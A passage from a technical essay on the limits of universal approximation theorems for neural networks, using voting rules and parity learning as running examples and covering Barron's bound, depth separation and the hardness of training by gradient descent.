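At profile 133, the third voter's first place moves from a to b, so a's score drops to 0 and b's rises to 1. Removing the neurons whose output weights are all 0 leaves only 74 of the 216 for Plurality. Representing any other rule requires changing only the output weights, so the same 216 hidden neurons can represent all of the more than 10¹⁸² rules, including absurd ones.

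A constant added to each output can replace the first neuron, which is always on, so 215 neurons are enough. This agrees with the mathematician Eduardo Sontag's observation that $n$ neurons can fit basically any $n + 1$ points.

Pinkus proves that $k$ neurons can fit any values at $k$ points exactly for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, so exact fitting does not depend on steps. The idea is that a function on $k$ points is a list of $k$ numbers, so these functions form a $k$-dimensional space. The functions that networks compute form a linear space inside it. A smaller linear space is never dense in a larger one of finite dimension, just as a plane does not come close to every point of three-dimensional space. Since the network functions are dense, they must fill the whole space, and $k$ suitable neurons are enough to span it.

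Every network that runs on a computer has a finite domain. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) notes that the classical theorems assume exact real numbers, and proves a counterpart for the rounded numbers that computers use. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) shows that floating-point networks can represent every function on their domain only if the first layer distinguishes every pair of inputs, as the three-digit code does for profiles. But a finite domain may be far too large for a table. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so a table for a rule with two such inputs would have more than 10¹⁹ entries.

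### Which activation functions work

In 1991, Hornik showed that for average error the activation function only has to be bounded and nonconstant, even if it is not a squashing function. (The printed statement of his Theorem 1 has "unbounded", but the abstract and the proof show that he meant "bounded".) For uniform error on compact sets, it also has to be continuous. These conditions allow the sine, which has no limit at infinity, and a bump that rises and falls back to 0. Hornik kept Cybenko's framework but used more Fourier analysis to prove that every bounded, nonconstant function is discriminatory.

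Hornik also proves that networks can approximate a function and its derivatives at the same time, up to any order for which the activation function has continuous derivatives. Two functions can have similar values but very different derivatives. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ is within 0.01 of zero everywhere, but its slope swings between −10 and 10. He mentions robots that have to learn smooth movements as a case where derivatives matter.

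Hornik concludes from these results that the architecture, not the choice of activation function, gives networks "the potential of being universal learning machines". The word "learning" goes beyond what he proved, since his theorems involve no data or training method. He also cautions that activation functions may perform differently in specific learning problems.

The ReLU is unbounded, so Hornik's theorems do not apply to it directly. However, $\max(0,z) - \max(0,z-1)$ is a ramp from 0 to 1, which is a squashing function. Two ReLU neurons can therefore replace one squashing neuron, so ReLU networks are dense too. Berzal uses the same construction.

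Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that one-layer networks with a continuous activation function are dense in the continuous functions, under uniform error on compact sets, if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. Their theorem also covers many activation functions with jumps. Pinkus, a co-author, later noted that Laurent Schwartz had essentially found the result for continuous activation functions in 1944.

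Polynomial activations fail because adding neurons never raises the degree. If $\sigma(z) = z^2$, each neuron computes $(wx + b)^2 = w^2x^2 + 2wbx + b^2$, and any weighted sum of such terms is at most quadratic. Three neurons are enough to produce every quadratic, so adding more doesn't improve the approximation. Every quadratic differs from $x^3$ by at least 1/4 somewhere between −1 and 1. The combination $f(1) - 2f(1/2) + 2f(-1/2) - f(-1)$ is 0 for every quadratic but 1.5 for $x^3$, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 6, so the error must be at least $1.5/6 = 1/4$ at one of these four points.

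To see why other functions succeed, suppose that $\sigma$ has derivatives of every order. The expression

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x + b) - \sigma(wx + b)}{h}$$

is a network with two neurons, and as $h$ shrinks it approaches $x\,\sigma'(wx+b)$. At $w = 0$ this is $x$ times the constant $\sigma'(b)$. Repeating the step $k$ times gives $x^k$ times the $k$-th derivative of $\sigma$ at $b$. If $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, there is a value of $b$ at which none of its derivatives is 0. Networks can therefore approximate every power of $x$, and hence every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on an interval, so the networks are too. With $\sigma(z) = e^z$, for instance, the three-neuron network

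$$100e^{0.1x} - 200 + 100e^{-0.1x}$$

is within 0.001 of $x^2$ for every $x$ between −1 and 1. The output weights are large and nearly cancel, and they grow further as the tolerance shrinks. Leshno and colleagues extend the argument to functions with kinks or jumps by first smoothing them, and to several inputs by adding up functions of one weighted sum each.

The biases also matter. Without them, a network of sine neurons computes a weighted sum of terms $\sin(wx)$, which is always 0 at $x = 0$, so its error there is 1 if the target is $\cos x$.

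### Failures, flukes and older families of functions

Hornik and colleagues drew two conclusions about practice. The first is that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. If the target is a function of the input, some network approximates it, so a failure must mean that the network was too small or that training did not find suitable weights. This reasoning is sound for one distribution of inputs and for the distance $\rho_\mu$. But a network can do very well by that standard and still fail because the inputs later come from another distribution, as with the ramp. It can also fail because the application requires accurate scores at every input, which a continuous network cannot provide if the target jumps.

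"Inadequate learning" also covers failures of optimization and generalization, and generalization can fail even when training fits every example. Suppose the examples show the winners at only 100 of the 216 profiles. About 10⁹⁸ rules fit these examples, and the network with 216 neurons can represent all of them. The density theorem gives no reason to expect training to find the intended one, although White proved separately that suitable methods recover a target as the data and the network grow together.

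Their second conclusion was that the successes of neural networks up to then were "not just flukes" but reflected universal approximation. This was a serious question in 1989 because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown twenty years earlier that networks without a hidden layer can represent only a narrow class of functions, and the recent successes might have come from selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems. Density rules out the possibility that networks with one hidden layer are also confined to a narrow class. Pinkus likewise holds that a model that is not dense is useless for general approximation, but that density does not imply an efficient method.

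The density theorems only weakly explain why networks succeed in practice. A practical network has a fixed size and learns its weights from limited data, while the theorems consider networks of all sizes, with weights chosen with full knowledge of the target. For example, one of the networks that Hornischer and Terzopoulou train to vote has four hidden layers of 128 neurons each, and the theorems do not establish which voting rules a network of that size can represent.

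Older families such as polynomials and Fourier series are also dense. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, add splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces) and wavelets (short, localized waves), and argue that universality therefore cannot be the main reason networks are so effective. Hornik and colleagues prove density by showing that networks can approximate sums of cosines, and Leshno and colleagues by showing that they can approximate polynomials. Both proofs rely on the density of an older family, so density cannot be an advantage over that family.

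Polynomials of degree 6 can also represent every voting rule for three voters and three alternatives. A voter ranks a over b over c exactly when two particular entries of the one-hot list are both 1. Each profile therefore has a product of six entries that is 1 at that profile and 0 at all others, and sums of these products give every possible table. One-layer networks with $\sigma(z) = z^6$ can represent all these tables too, even though Leshno and colleagues' theorem rules out this activation function for continuous targets in general.

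Pinkus considered the possibility that one-layer networks approximate smooth functions no more efficiently than polynomials do. If so, he wrote, "one cannot but wonder if it is really worthwhile using this model".

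## How large the network must be

Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems need astronomically many neurons, and the simplest construction for several inputs does. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe it for a continuous function of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. The construction divides the input cube into cells of side $\delta$, small enough that the function barely changes within a cell. A ReLU network with two hidden layers then approximates the function by one value per cell, with a small average error. This takes on the order of $(1/\delta)^d$ neurons. For $\delta = 0.1$ and 10 inputs, there are $10^{10}$ cells, and storing one 32-bit number for each takes 40 gigabytes. With 20 inputs, there are $10^{20}$ cells.

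Smoother functions need fewer neurons. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), which studies a related architecture, cites a network size of order $\epsilon^{-d/n}$ for approximating functions of $d$ inputs with $n$ bounded derivatives to within a uniform error $\epsilon$. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, this formula gives $10^{10}$ neurons for $n = 1$, 100,000 for $n = 2$ and 100 for $n = 5$.

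These figures are upper bounds, and a cleverer construction might do better. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* therefore stresses that only a worst-case lower bound can prove a curse of dimensionality. Counting gives such a bound. A cone of height 0.05 and slope 1 can point either up or down in each of the $10^{10}$ cells, which gives $2^{10^{10}}$ functions, none steeper than 1. Any two differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cell, so no network can approximate both with an error below 0.05. Approximating all the functions that closely therefore takes at least $2^{10^{10}}$ different networks, and telling these apart takes $10^{10}$ bits, or 312.5 million 32-bit weights. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Huang, 2025) likewise confirms the curse for networks with one hidden layer, for classes of functions defined by their derivatives.

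### Barron's bound

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a class of functions for which one hidden layer does much better. He writes the function as a combination of waves,

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \int e^{i\boldsymbol{\omega}\cdot\mathbf{x}}\,\hat f(\boldsymbol{\omega})\,d\boldsymbol{\omega}, \qquad C_f = \int |\boldsymbol{\omega}|\,|\hat f(\boldsymbol{\omega})|\,d\boldsymbol{\omega}.$$

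Each wave has a frequency vector $\boldsymbol{\omega}$, whose length measures how fast the wave oscillates, and an amplitude $|\hat f(\boldsymbol{\omega})|$. $C_f$ is the sum of the amplitudes, each multiplied by the length of its frequency vector. For example, $0.5\cos(3x_1) + 0.2\cos(10x_2)$ has $C_f = 1.5 + 2 = 3.5$.

Barron proves that for every probability distribution $\mu$ on a ball of radius $r$ around the origin, and every $m$, some network $F_m$ with $m$ sigmoidal neurons and an added constant satisfies

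$$\int (f - F_m)^2\,d\mu \le \frac{(2rC_f)^2}{m}.$$

The root mean square error is therefore at most $2rC_f/\sqrt{m}$. The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent, so halving this bound takes four times as many neurons whether there are 2 inputs or 200.

The proof chooses neurons at random. It picks a wave with probability proportional to its amplitude times its frequency, and rescales it so that its slope is at most $C_f$. The average of these random waves is $f$, up to an additive constant. As in Cybenko's proof, a staircase approximates each wave. The heights of its steps add up to at most $2rC_f$, so $f$ is, again up to a constant, an average of single steps of height $2rC_f$, some up and some down. A single step drawn at random has an expected squared error of at most $(2rC_f)^2$, and averaging $m$ independent draws divides this bound by $m$. Since the bound holds on average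 over all sets of $m$ draws, at least one set meets it. Steep sigmoids then replace the steps. For the same reason, the error of an opinion poll depends on how many people are asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Barron's example of a function with a small $C_f$ is the bell curve $f(\mathbf{x}) = e^{-|\mathbf{x}|^2/2}$. Its $\hat f$ is the density of a standard normal distribution, so $C_f$ is the average length of a standard normal vector, which is at most $\sqrt d$. Take ten inputs and a ball of radius 3, on which $f$ ranges from 1 at the centre to 0.011 at the edge. The squared error is then at most $(2 \cdot 3 \cdot \sqrt{10})^2/m = 360/m$, so 36,000 neurons bring the root mean square error down to 0.1. A grid of cells with side 0.1 would also achieve an error of 0.1, but filling the ball takes about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ cells. (The grid's guarantee is stronger, since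 it limits the error at every point.)

This partly answers Pinkus's doubt about whether one-layer networks are worth using. Polynomials and Fourier series combine functions fixed in advance and adjust only their coefficients. Barron shows that for any choice of $n$ fixed functions, the worst error over functions with a given limit on $C_f$ falls no faster than $n^{-1/d}$. With ten inputs, halving the error takes at least about 1,000 times as many functions. A network avoids this because it also adjusts the direction and position of each step.

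Later work improved the rate slightly. Mukherjee and Talukdar report Makovoz's result that the error falls as $m^{-1/2-1/(2d)}$. In *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Mao and Xu (2026) give $m^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$ as the sharp rate for ReLU networks on a closely related class. With ten inputs, halving the error takes 4 times as many neurons at Barron's rate, 3.5 times at Makovoz's and 2.9 times at the sharp rate. In *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks*, Liao, Ming and Yu (2025) instead extend Barron's rate to a larger class of functions. They weight the amplitudes by only the square root of the frequency, which allows functions with more fast oscillation.

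### When the Fourier quantity is itself large

The dimension can return through $C_f$. Barron warns that $C_f$ is often exponentially large in $d$, and that having enough bounded derivatives makes it finite but not small. For example, let

$$h(t) = \frac{3\sin t + \sin 3t}{\sqrt 8}, \qquad f(\mathbf{x}) = h(x_1)\,h(x_2)\cdots h(x_d).$$

The function $h$ stays between −1 and 1, and so does $f$. But the amplitudes in $h$ add up to $4/\sqrt 8 = \sqrt 2$, so those in $f$ add up to $2^{d/2}$ once the product is multiplied out. Every wave in $f$ has a frequency of at least $\sqrt d$, so $C_f$ is at least $\sqrt d \cdot 2^{d/2}$. The number of neurons in Barron's bound is proportional to $C_f^2$, so it grows at least as fast as $d \cdot 2^d$, which is about 10,000 for 10 inputs and $10^{32}$ for 100.

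Decision rules raise a further difficulty because they jump between outputs, while a function with finite $C_f$ has no jumps. As before, this does not matter on a finite domain. For functions of $d$ yes-or-no inputs, Barron estimates $C_f$ from the Fourier coefficients and shows that a decision tree with $T$ nodes has $C_f \le \pi T d$. The Fourier estimate for the majority rule grows faster than any polynomial in $d$, yet a single step neuron can compute majority exactly by counting the yes votes. A large estimate of $C_f$ is therefore not evidence that a rule needs a large network.

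### What depth buys

Some functions need far fewer neurons if the network has many layers. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, starts from a tent function, which two ReLU neurons compute for $z$ between 0 and 1:

$$T(z) = 2\max(0, z) - 4\max(0, z - \tfrac12).$$

The tent function rises from 0 at $z = 0$ to 1 at $z = 1/2$ and falls back to 0 at $z = 1$. Feeding its output into a second tent gives two peaks, because the first tent covers the whole range from 0 to 1 on each half of the interval, and the second rises and falls once each time. Each further tent doubles the number of peaks, so $k$ tents in a row give a sawtooth with $2^{k-1}$ peaks and $2^k$ straight pieces.

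The output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can bend at most once per neuron, so the network needs at least $2^k - 1$ neurons to reproduce the sawtooth exactly.

| Tents in a row | Neurons in the deep network | Peaks | Neurons needed in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 16 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | at least 1,023 |
| 30 | 60 | 536,870,912 | at least 1,073,741,823 |

Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), explains this by counting the pieces of piecewise linear functions. Adding two such functions gives at most the sum of their piece counts, while composing them can give the product.

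Approximating the sawtooth is hard for shallow networks too. A function with few pieces crosses the height 1/2 only a few times, so it stays on one side of 1/2 over long stretches in which the sawtooth crosses repeatedly. Telgarsky proves that for every $k$ there is a function that a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ neurons computes exactly, but that every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ neurons approximates with an average error of at least 1/64. (Always answering 1/2 gives an average error of 1/4.) For $k = 20$, the deep network has 24,012 neurons, while a 20-layer network with a million neurons still has an average error of at least 1/64. The deep network has fewer than $2^k$ neurons only when $k$ is at least 13; for $k = 10$, it has 3,012 neurons, compared with 1,024 for the shallow network.

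The sawtooth is an extreme target. Each tent doubles the slope and uses up one binary digit of the input. If the inputs are fractions with 24 binary digits, 25 or more tents in a row always return 0, which a network with no neurons can also do. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) finds that the advantage of depth on the sawtooth disappears if networks are measured by the size of their weights instead of their number of neurons. Eldan and Shamir, in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), avoid such steep targets. They construct functions of $d$ inputs whose steepness grows only polynomially with $d$, and for which adding a second hidden layer exponentially reduces the number of neurons needed. According to *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021), proving that some well-behaved function cannot be approximated by polynomial-size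 networks of depth 6 or more would mean overcoming the "natural proofs" barrier, a known obstacle in complexity theory.

Depth also helps with less artificial functions, though it does not remove the curse of dimensionality. Liao and colleagues show that using $L$ hidden layers can improve the rate at which error falls with network size $N$ from $N^{-s}$ to $N^{-sL}$, as long as $sL$ is at most 1/2. For $s = 1/8$, halving the error requires a network 256 times as large with one hidden layer, but 4 times as large with four. For smooth functions in general, Mukherjee and Talukdar present a theorem by Kohler and Langer that gives the same accuracy for a wide network and a deep one. Either the width or the depth has to grow like $M^d$, where $M$ is set by the accuracy.

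### Counting the rules a network can compute

Any architecture with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each can compute at most $2^{Wb}$ different functions, one for each setting of the weights. The true number is smaller, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer along with their weights leaves the function unchanged.

This hardly matters for three voters and three alternatives, where telling the $7^{216}$ rules apart takes 607 bits, or 19 weights of 32 bits. It matters much more for larger elections. The smallest network that Hornischer and Terzopoulou use for up to 55 voters and 5 alternatives ignores the order of the voters and has 45,585 weights, or 1,458,720 bits at 32 bits per weight.

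Five alternatives allow 120 rankings and 31 non-empty sets of winners. With exactly 55 voters there are $120^{55}$ profiles. If the voters are interchangeable, only the number of ballots for each ranking matters, which leaves $\binom{174}{55}$ profiles.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Profiles | about 2.3 × 10¹¹⁴ |
| Profiles with interchangeable voters | about 9.1 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Rules | about $10^{3.4 \times 10^{114}}$ |
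| Anonymous rules | about $10^{1.4 \times 10^{46}}$ |
| Rules that the network can compute | at most about $10^{439{,}118}$ |

The network can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the anonymous rules. Representing all of them would take about $1.4 \times 10^{45}$ weights. Requiring the rules to treat all alternatives alike too divides the exponent in the number of rules by about 120, leaving around $10^{10^{44}}$ rules.

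Tolerating errors does not help, because for nearly every rule even the best setting of the weights does almost no better than guessing. A rule drawn at random agrees with any given rule at about 1 in 31 anonymous profiles, as guessing would, and with so many profiles the share is almost always very close to that. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value. It implies that the chance that at least one setting of the weights agrees with the random rule at more than $1/31 + 10^{-20}$ of the profiles is below $10^{-300{,}000}$.

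Useful voting rules are not typical, so this does not rule out a search for them. Writing down a typical anonymous rule takes about $4.5 \times 10^{46}$ bits, whereas the rules that people use have short descriptions. Under Borda or any other scoring rule, each alternative's score is a weighted sum of the one-hot entries. One step neuron per ordered pair of alternatives can check whether the first scores at least as high as the second, and an alternative wins if all four of its neurons are on. This takes 20 neurons for any number of voters. The Copeland rule, which elects the alternatives that win the most pairwise majority contests, needs 20 neurons to decide the contests and 20 more to compare the results. Networks with 45,585 weights are more than large enough to represent any of these rules.

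It is less clear whether the networks also have room for useful rules that nobody has thought of. Programs of up to 10,000 characters can express only about $10^{24{,}000}$ rules, far fewer than the $10^{439{,}118}$ settings of the weights. But having enough settings does not guarantee that any of them computes the right rule, since a short program may run for a very long time. If a rule takes a manageable number of steps to compute, one can unroll the steps into a network not much larger than the number of steps. That network may still not fit into 45,585 weights or the chosen architecture.

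### Weights with endless digits

The counting argument assumes that weights have finitely many digits. Without this assumption, a single number can store any table. For example, $\alpha = 0.378205$ stores the values 0.37, 0.82 and 0.05 by joining their decimal digits. Multiplying $\alpha$ by 100 and dropping the whole part gives 0.8205, which matches the second value to two digits, and repeating this gives 0.05. A number with 216 decimal digits can likewise store any voting rule for three voters and three alternatives, using one digit from 1 to 7 for the set of winners at each profile.

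Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, turns this trick into a smooth formula with one adjustable parameter,

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right),$$

where $x = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ is the position in the data and $\tau$ is the number of bits per value. Multiplying by $2^\tau$ shifts the binary digits by one value, and the sine discards the whole part. With suitable values of $\alpha$, Boué's formula draws animals, produces small colour images and plays a recording of "Hello world". But 1,000 values at 8 bits each need an $\alpha$ with about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula stores the data without compressing them, and Boué shows that it cannot predict how a time series continues.

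With special activation functions, a neural network of fixed size can also approximate every continuous function as closely as desired. Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proves this for networks whose neurons use sine and arcsine. Only the weights depend on the target function and the tolerance, and the number of neurons grows only like $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Maiorov and Pinkus had found an activation function with this property in 1999, but it was very complicated. Its graph contains pieces of a countable dense set of functions, laid end to end so that a weight can select the right one.

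Yarotsky's proof is easiest to follow for a simpler pair of activations, one of which rounds down to a whole number. Rounding assigns a number from 1 to $N$ to each cell of a fine grid, and the network must return the right value $y_n$ for each cell. It computes the fractional part of $s\,a_n$, where $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are fixed numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others. As $s$ grows, the list of fractional parts comes arbitrarily close to every possible list of values between 0 and 1, so some $s$ fits all the cells at once. For example, with two cells, $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = \sqrt2$, and targets of 0.3 and 0.8, $s = 13.3$ gives 0.300 and 0.809, and $s = 153.3$ gives 0.300 and 0.799. More cells or a smaller tolerance $\epsilon$ require a larger $s$, and with $N$ cells the search runs through roughly $(1/\epsilon)^N$ possibilities. The grid still has $(1/\delta)^d$ cells,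 but the network stores their values in the digits of the single weight $s$ instead of in separate neurons.

Mao and Xu give an even smaller example for functions of one variable, $\theta_1\cos(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3 x\rfloor))$, where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. Its three parameters are enough to approximate every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. They conclude that the number of parameters is not a meaningful measure of efficiency and count bits instead. With $N$ parameters, deep ReLU networks approximate functions of $d$ variables with $r$ derivatives to an error of order $N^{-2r/d}$, compared with $N^{-r/d}$ for classical methods. When size is measured in bits, no method improves on the classical order, because $B$ bits can distinguish at most $2^B$ functions.

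Most activation functions used in practice do not allow the trick, even with unlimited digits. Yarotsky shows that the output of a fixed-size network of such neurons can cross zero only a limited number of times, whatever its weights, so it cannot follow a target that oscillates more often. Telgarsky bounds the number of ways a ReLU network with real-valued weights can label a given set of points. The labels change only when the weights cross certain surfaces, and the number of regions between these surfaces grows only as a power of the number of points. With 45,585 weights, such a network can represent fewer than $10^{10^8}$ voting rules on the $9.1 \times 10^{45}$ anonymous profiles.

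## Parity: a rule that small networks can hold and gradient descent fails to find

Training can fail to find a rule even when a very small network can represent it exactly. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even.

### Parity on a hidden subset

A parity rule takes $n$ inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of the inputs in some fixed subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees examples of inputs with their outputs but does not know which inputs are in the subset. Suppose $n$ people choose between a and b, and a wins if an odd number of the voters in a secret group $S$ prefer it. With three voters and $S = \{1, 3\}$, a wins if exactly one of voters 1 and 3 prefers it, and voter 2 has no influence.

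Each input either counts or does not, so there are $2^n$ parities, or about a billion for $n = 30$. The problem is hard because we don't know which inputs count. Someone who knows can set the network's weights by hand. If we treat the parities as voting rules, requiring anonymity, meaning that all voters are treated alike, would leave only two, one that ignores everybody and one that counts everybody.

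One hidden layer of $n$ step neurons is enough. The two-neuron network for "exactly one of two inputs is 1" already computes the parity of two inputs, and the same pattern continues. Let $c$ be the number of ones among the inputs that count. Each neuron compares $c$ with a different threshold, and the output weights alternate between 1 and −1. For three inputs that all count, the network is

$$\sigma(c - 0.5) - \sigma(c - 1.5) + \sigma(c - 2.5), \qquad c = x_1 + x_2 + x_3.$$

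| Ones | $\sigma(c-0.5)$ | $\sigma(c-1.5)$ | $\sigma(c-2.5)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Inputs that do not affect the parity get weight 0 in every neuron. For $n = 30$, the network has 30 neurons and a total of 960 weights and biases. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah give a similar construction with about $3n/2$ ReLU neurons in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). Barak, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that a single sine neuron can also compute parity, because $\cos(\pi c)$ is 1 when the count $c$ is even and −1 when it is odd.

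Some architectures cannot represent parity. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, needs at least two layers to compute parity for inputs of every length. Flipping any of the $n$ input bits changes the parity, but in a function that a one-layer transformer computes, on average only about $\sqrt n$ of the bits change the output when flipped, up to logarithmic factors. No training method can therefore make a one-layer transformer compute parity at every length, whereas the networks above can represent parity and the only problem is finding the weights.

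### Why the gradient hardly depends on the subset

If we write each bit as +1 instead of 0 and −1 instead of 1, the parity on $S$ is the product of the bits in $S$, $\chi_S(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$, which is −1 if an odd number of those bits are −1. Multiplying two different parities $\chi_S$ and $\chi_T$ gives the product of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets, because the bits in both appear squared and $x_i^2 = 1$. If all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely, this product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages 0. Functions whose product averages 0 are called orthogonal.

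Two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible inputs. A guess that is right about 29 of 30 input bits and wrong about one is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss, so accuracy can't guide a search toward the correct parity.

The same fact limits the gradient. Let $F_w$ be any network with weights $w$, and let $g_j(\mathbf{x})$ be the rate at which its output changes with the weight $w_j$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs, the gradient of the squared error is

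$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_j}\,\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(F_w - \chi_S)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[F_w\,g_j] - \mathbb{E}[\chi_S\,g_j].$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[F_w\,g_j]$ is the same for every subset. Only $\mathbb{E}[\chi_S\,g_j]$, the correlation between $g_j$ and the target, depends on $S$. The $2^n$ parities are orthogonal and span all functions of $n$ bits, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of these correlations add up to $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$. Their average over subsets is $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]/2^n$. Adding up over all weights, we find that the part of the gradient that depends on $S$ has an average squared length of

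$$\frac{G^2}{2^n}, \qquad G^2 = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[g_j^2].$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a bound of this form for the squared error and for common classification losses. The length itself is typically about $G/2^{n/2}$, which is $G/32{,}768$ for $n = 30$ and about $10^{-15}\,G$ for $n = 100$. The size of the network affects the bound only through $G$, so a wider or deeper network does not help unless $G$ grows exponentially.

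A 32-bit number keeps about seven decimal digits, so if the shared part of the gradient is of size $G$, rounding errors hide such a small signal from about $n = 48$. Sampling error hides it at smaller $n$, because an average over $b$ examples has a random error of about $G/\sqrt b$, which falls to the size of the signal only when $b$ is about $2^n$, the number of possible inputs. When the signal is hidden, the weights after one step are practically the same whichever subset is the right one, so the next gradient is too, and so on.

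In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this by training a network to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of $n$ input bits. The network had one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU neurons, several times as many as it needs. Training got harder as $n$ grew, and at around $n = 30$ the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. A computer can check all of the roughly one billion subsets at that size, so the failure came from the training method rather than the size of the problem.

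A much faster method than trying all subsets has been known for a long time. Going back to zeros and ones, let $s_i$ be 1 if input $i$ counts and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns $s_i$, in which only odd and even matter. Suppose $n = 3$ and the examples are 110 with answer 1, 011 with answer 1, and 111 with answer 0. Then $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_2 + s_3$ are odd, and $s_1 + s_2 + s_3$ is even. Comparing the first equation with the last gives $s_3 = 1$, so $s_2 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$, and the subset is $\{1, 3\}$. This is Gaussian elimination, which takes on the order of $n$ examples and $n^3$ steps. The examples therefore contain enough information, and gradient descent fails to extract it. (Limits on what any algorithm can learn from a given number of examples are a separate matter.)

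### What the impossibility results assume

Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no efficient *statistical query* algorithm learns the parities. Such an algorithm can query only the average of some quantity over all inputs, not individual examples. The answer may be off by a small tolerance, which can shrink no faster than an inverse power of $n$.

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) apply this to networks and show that gradient descent cannot learn the class of ReLU networks with width proportional to $n$ in polynomially many steps. The proof combines Kearns's theorem with the fact that networks of this width can compute every parity. They model gradient descent as a statistical query algorithm in which each query is for the expected gradient, or the expected value, of a bounded loss of some differentiable model of polynomial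 size. This covers gradient descent on the full distribution but not stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a small batch at a time. The result implies that gradient descent fails on some targets in the class, but it may still learn most of them efficiently.

Any class that contains all the parities is at least as hard for gradient descent to search. A class of networks that satisfies universal approximation, meaning that it is dense in the functions of $n$ bits, contains networks for all the parities, so gradient descent cannot fully search it in this sense.

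A tolerance differs from ordinary rounding or noise because an adversary may choose the errors within it. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that an earlier theorem was stated for every sufficiently small error in the gradient but holds only for certain errors that an adversary picks to hide the target. They extend the theorem to training on a finite sample, still with adversarial errors. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show that the obstacle remains with random noise, so it depends on some noise but not on an adversary. They consider a polynomial-size network trained by full gradient descent for fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps, with Gaussian noise of variance at least $2^{-n/10}$ added to the weights at each step. If the learning rate and the derivatives are at most $2^{n/10}$,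 the accuracy stays below $1/2 + 2^{-n/10}$ for all sufficiently large $n$. For $n = 1000$, these limits allow $10^{30}$ steps and a noise variance as small as $10^{-30}$.

### Training is NP-hard, in the worst case

A second, unrelated kind of hardness is NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1992 that minimizing the training error is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden neurons, and even if such a network produced the data. Researchers later found the same for other architectures, including the single ReLU neuron mentioned earlier.

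These theorems show that, unless all those problems are easy, every efficient method fails on some data sets, but they do not show that such data sets are common or come up in practice. The theorems also depend on the size of the network, because with as many neurons as examples the staircase construction fits the data perfectly, though it may not do well on new inputs.

Gaussian elimination easily finds a parity that fits the examples, but gradient descent fails on nearly every subset of inputs. This result covers only parities, which are unusual targets, and it assumes that all inputs are equally likely. If each bit is instead independently 0 with probability 0.9, the parities are no longer orthogonal, and a partly correct guess is right more than half the time. For example, a guess that leaves out one input of the hidden subset is right whenever that bit is 0, which is 90% of the time.

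*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) uses such differences to prove that, for one family of input distributions, a gradient-based algorithm learns functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently. Furman and colleagues conclude more generally that deep learning must rely on some property that practical targets have and worst-case targets lack. A tendency of networks to produce simple functions may be part of the explanation.

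### Networks built to emulate other algorithms

Abbe and Sandon also prove that for every learning problem some efficient algorithm can solve from examples, there is a network of polynomial size that solves it almost as accurately when trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. This includes parity, which at first seems to contradict the negative results above. The architecture and initial weights do not depend on the target, and the result still holds with a small amount of noise in the weights.

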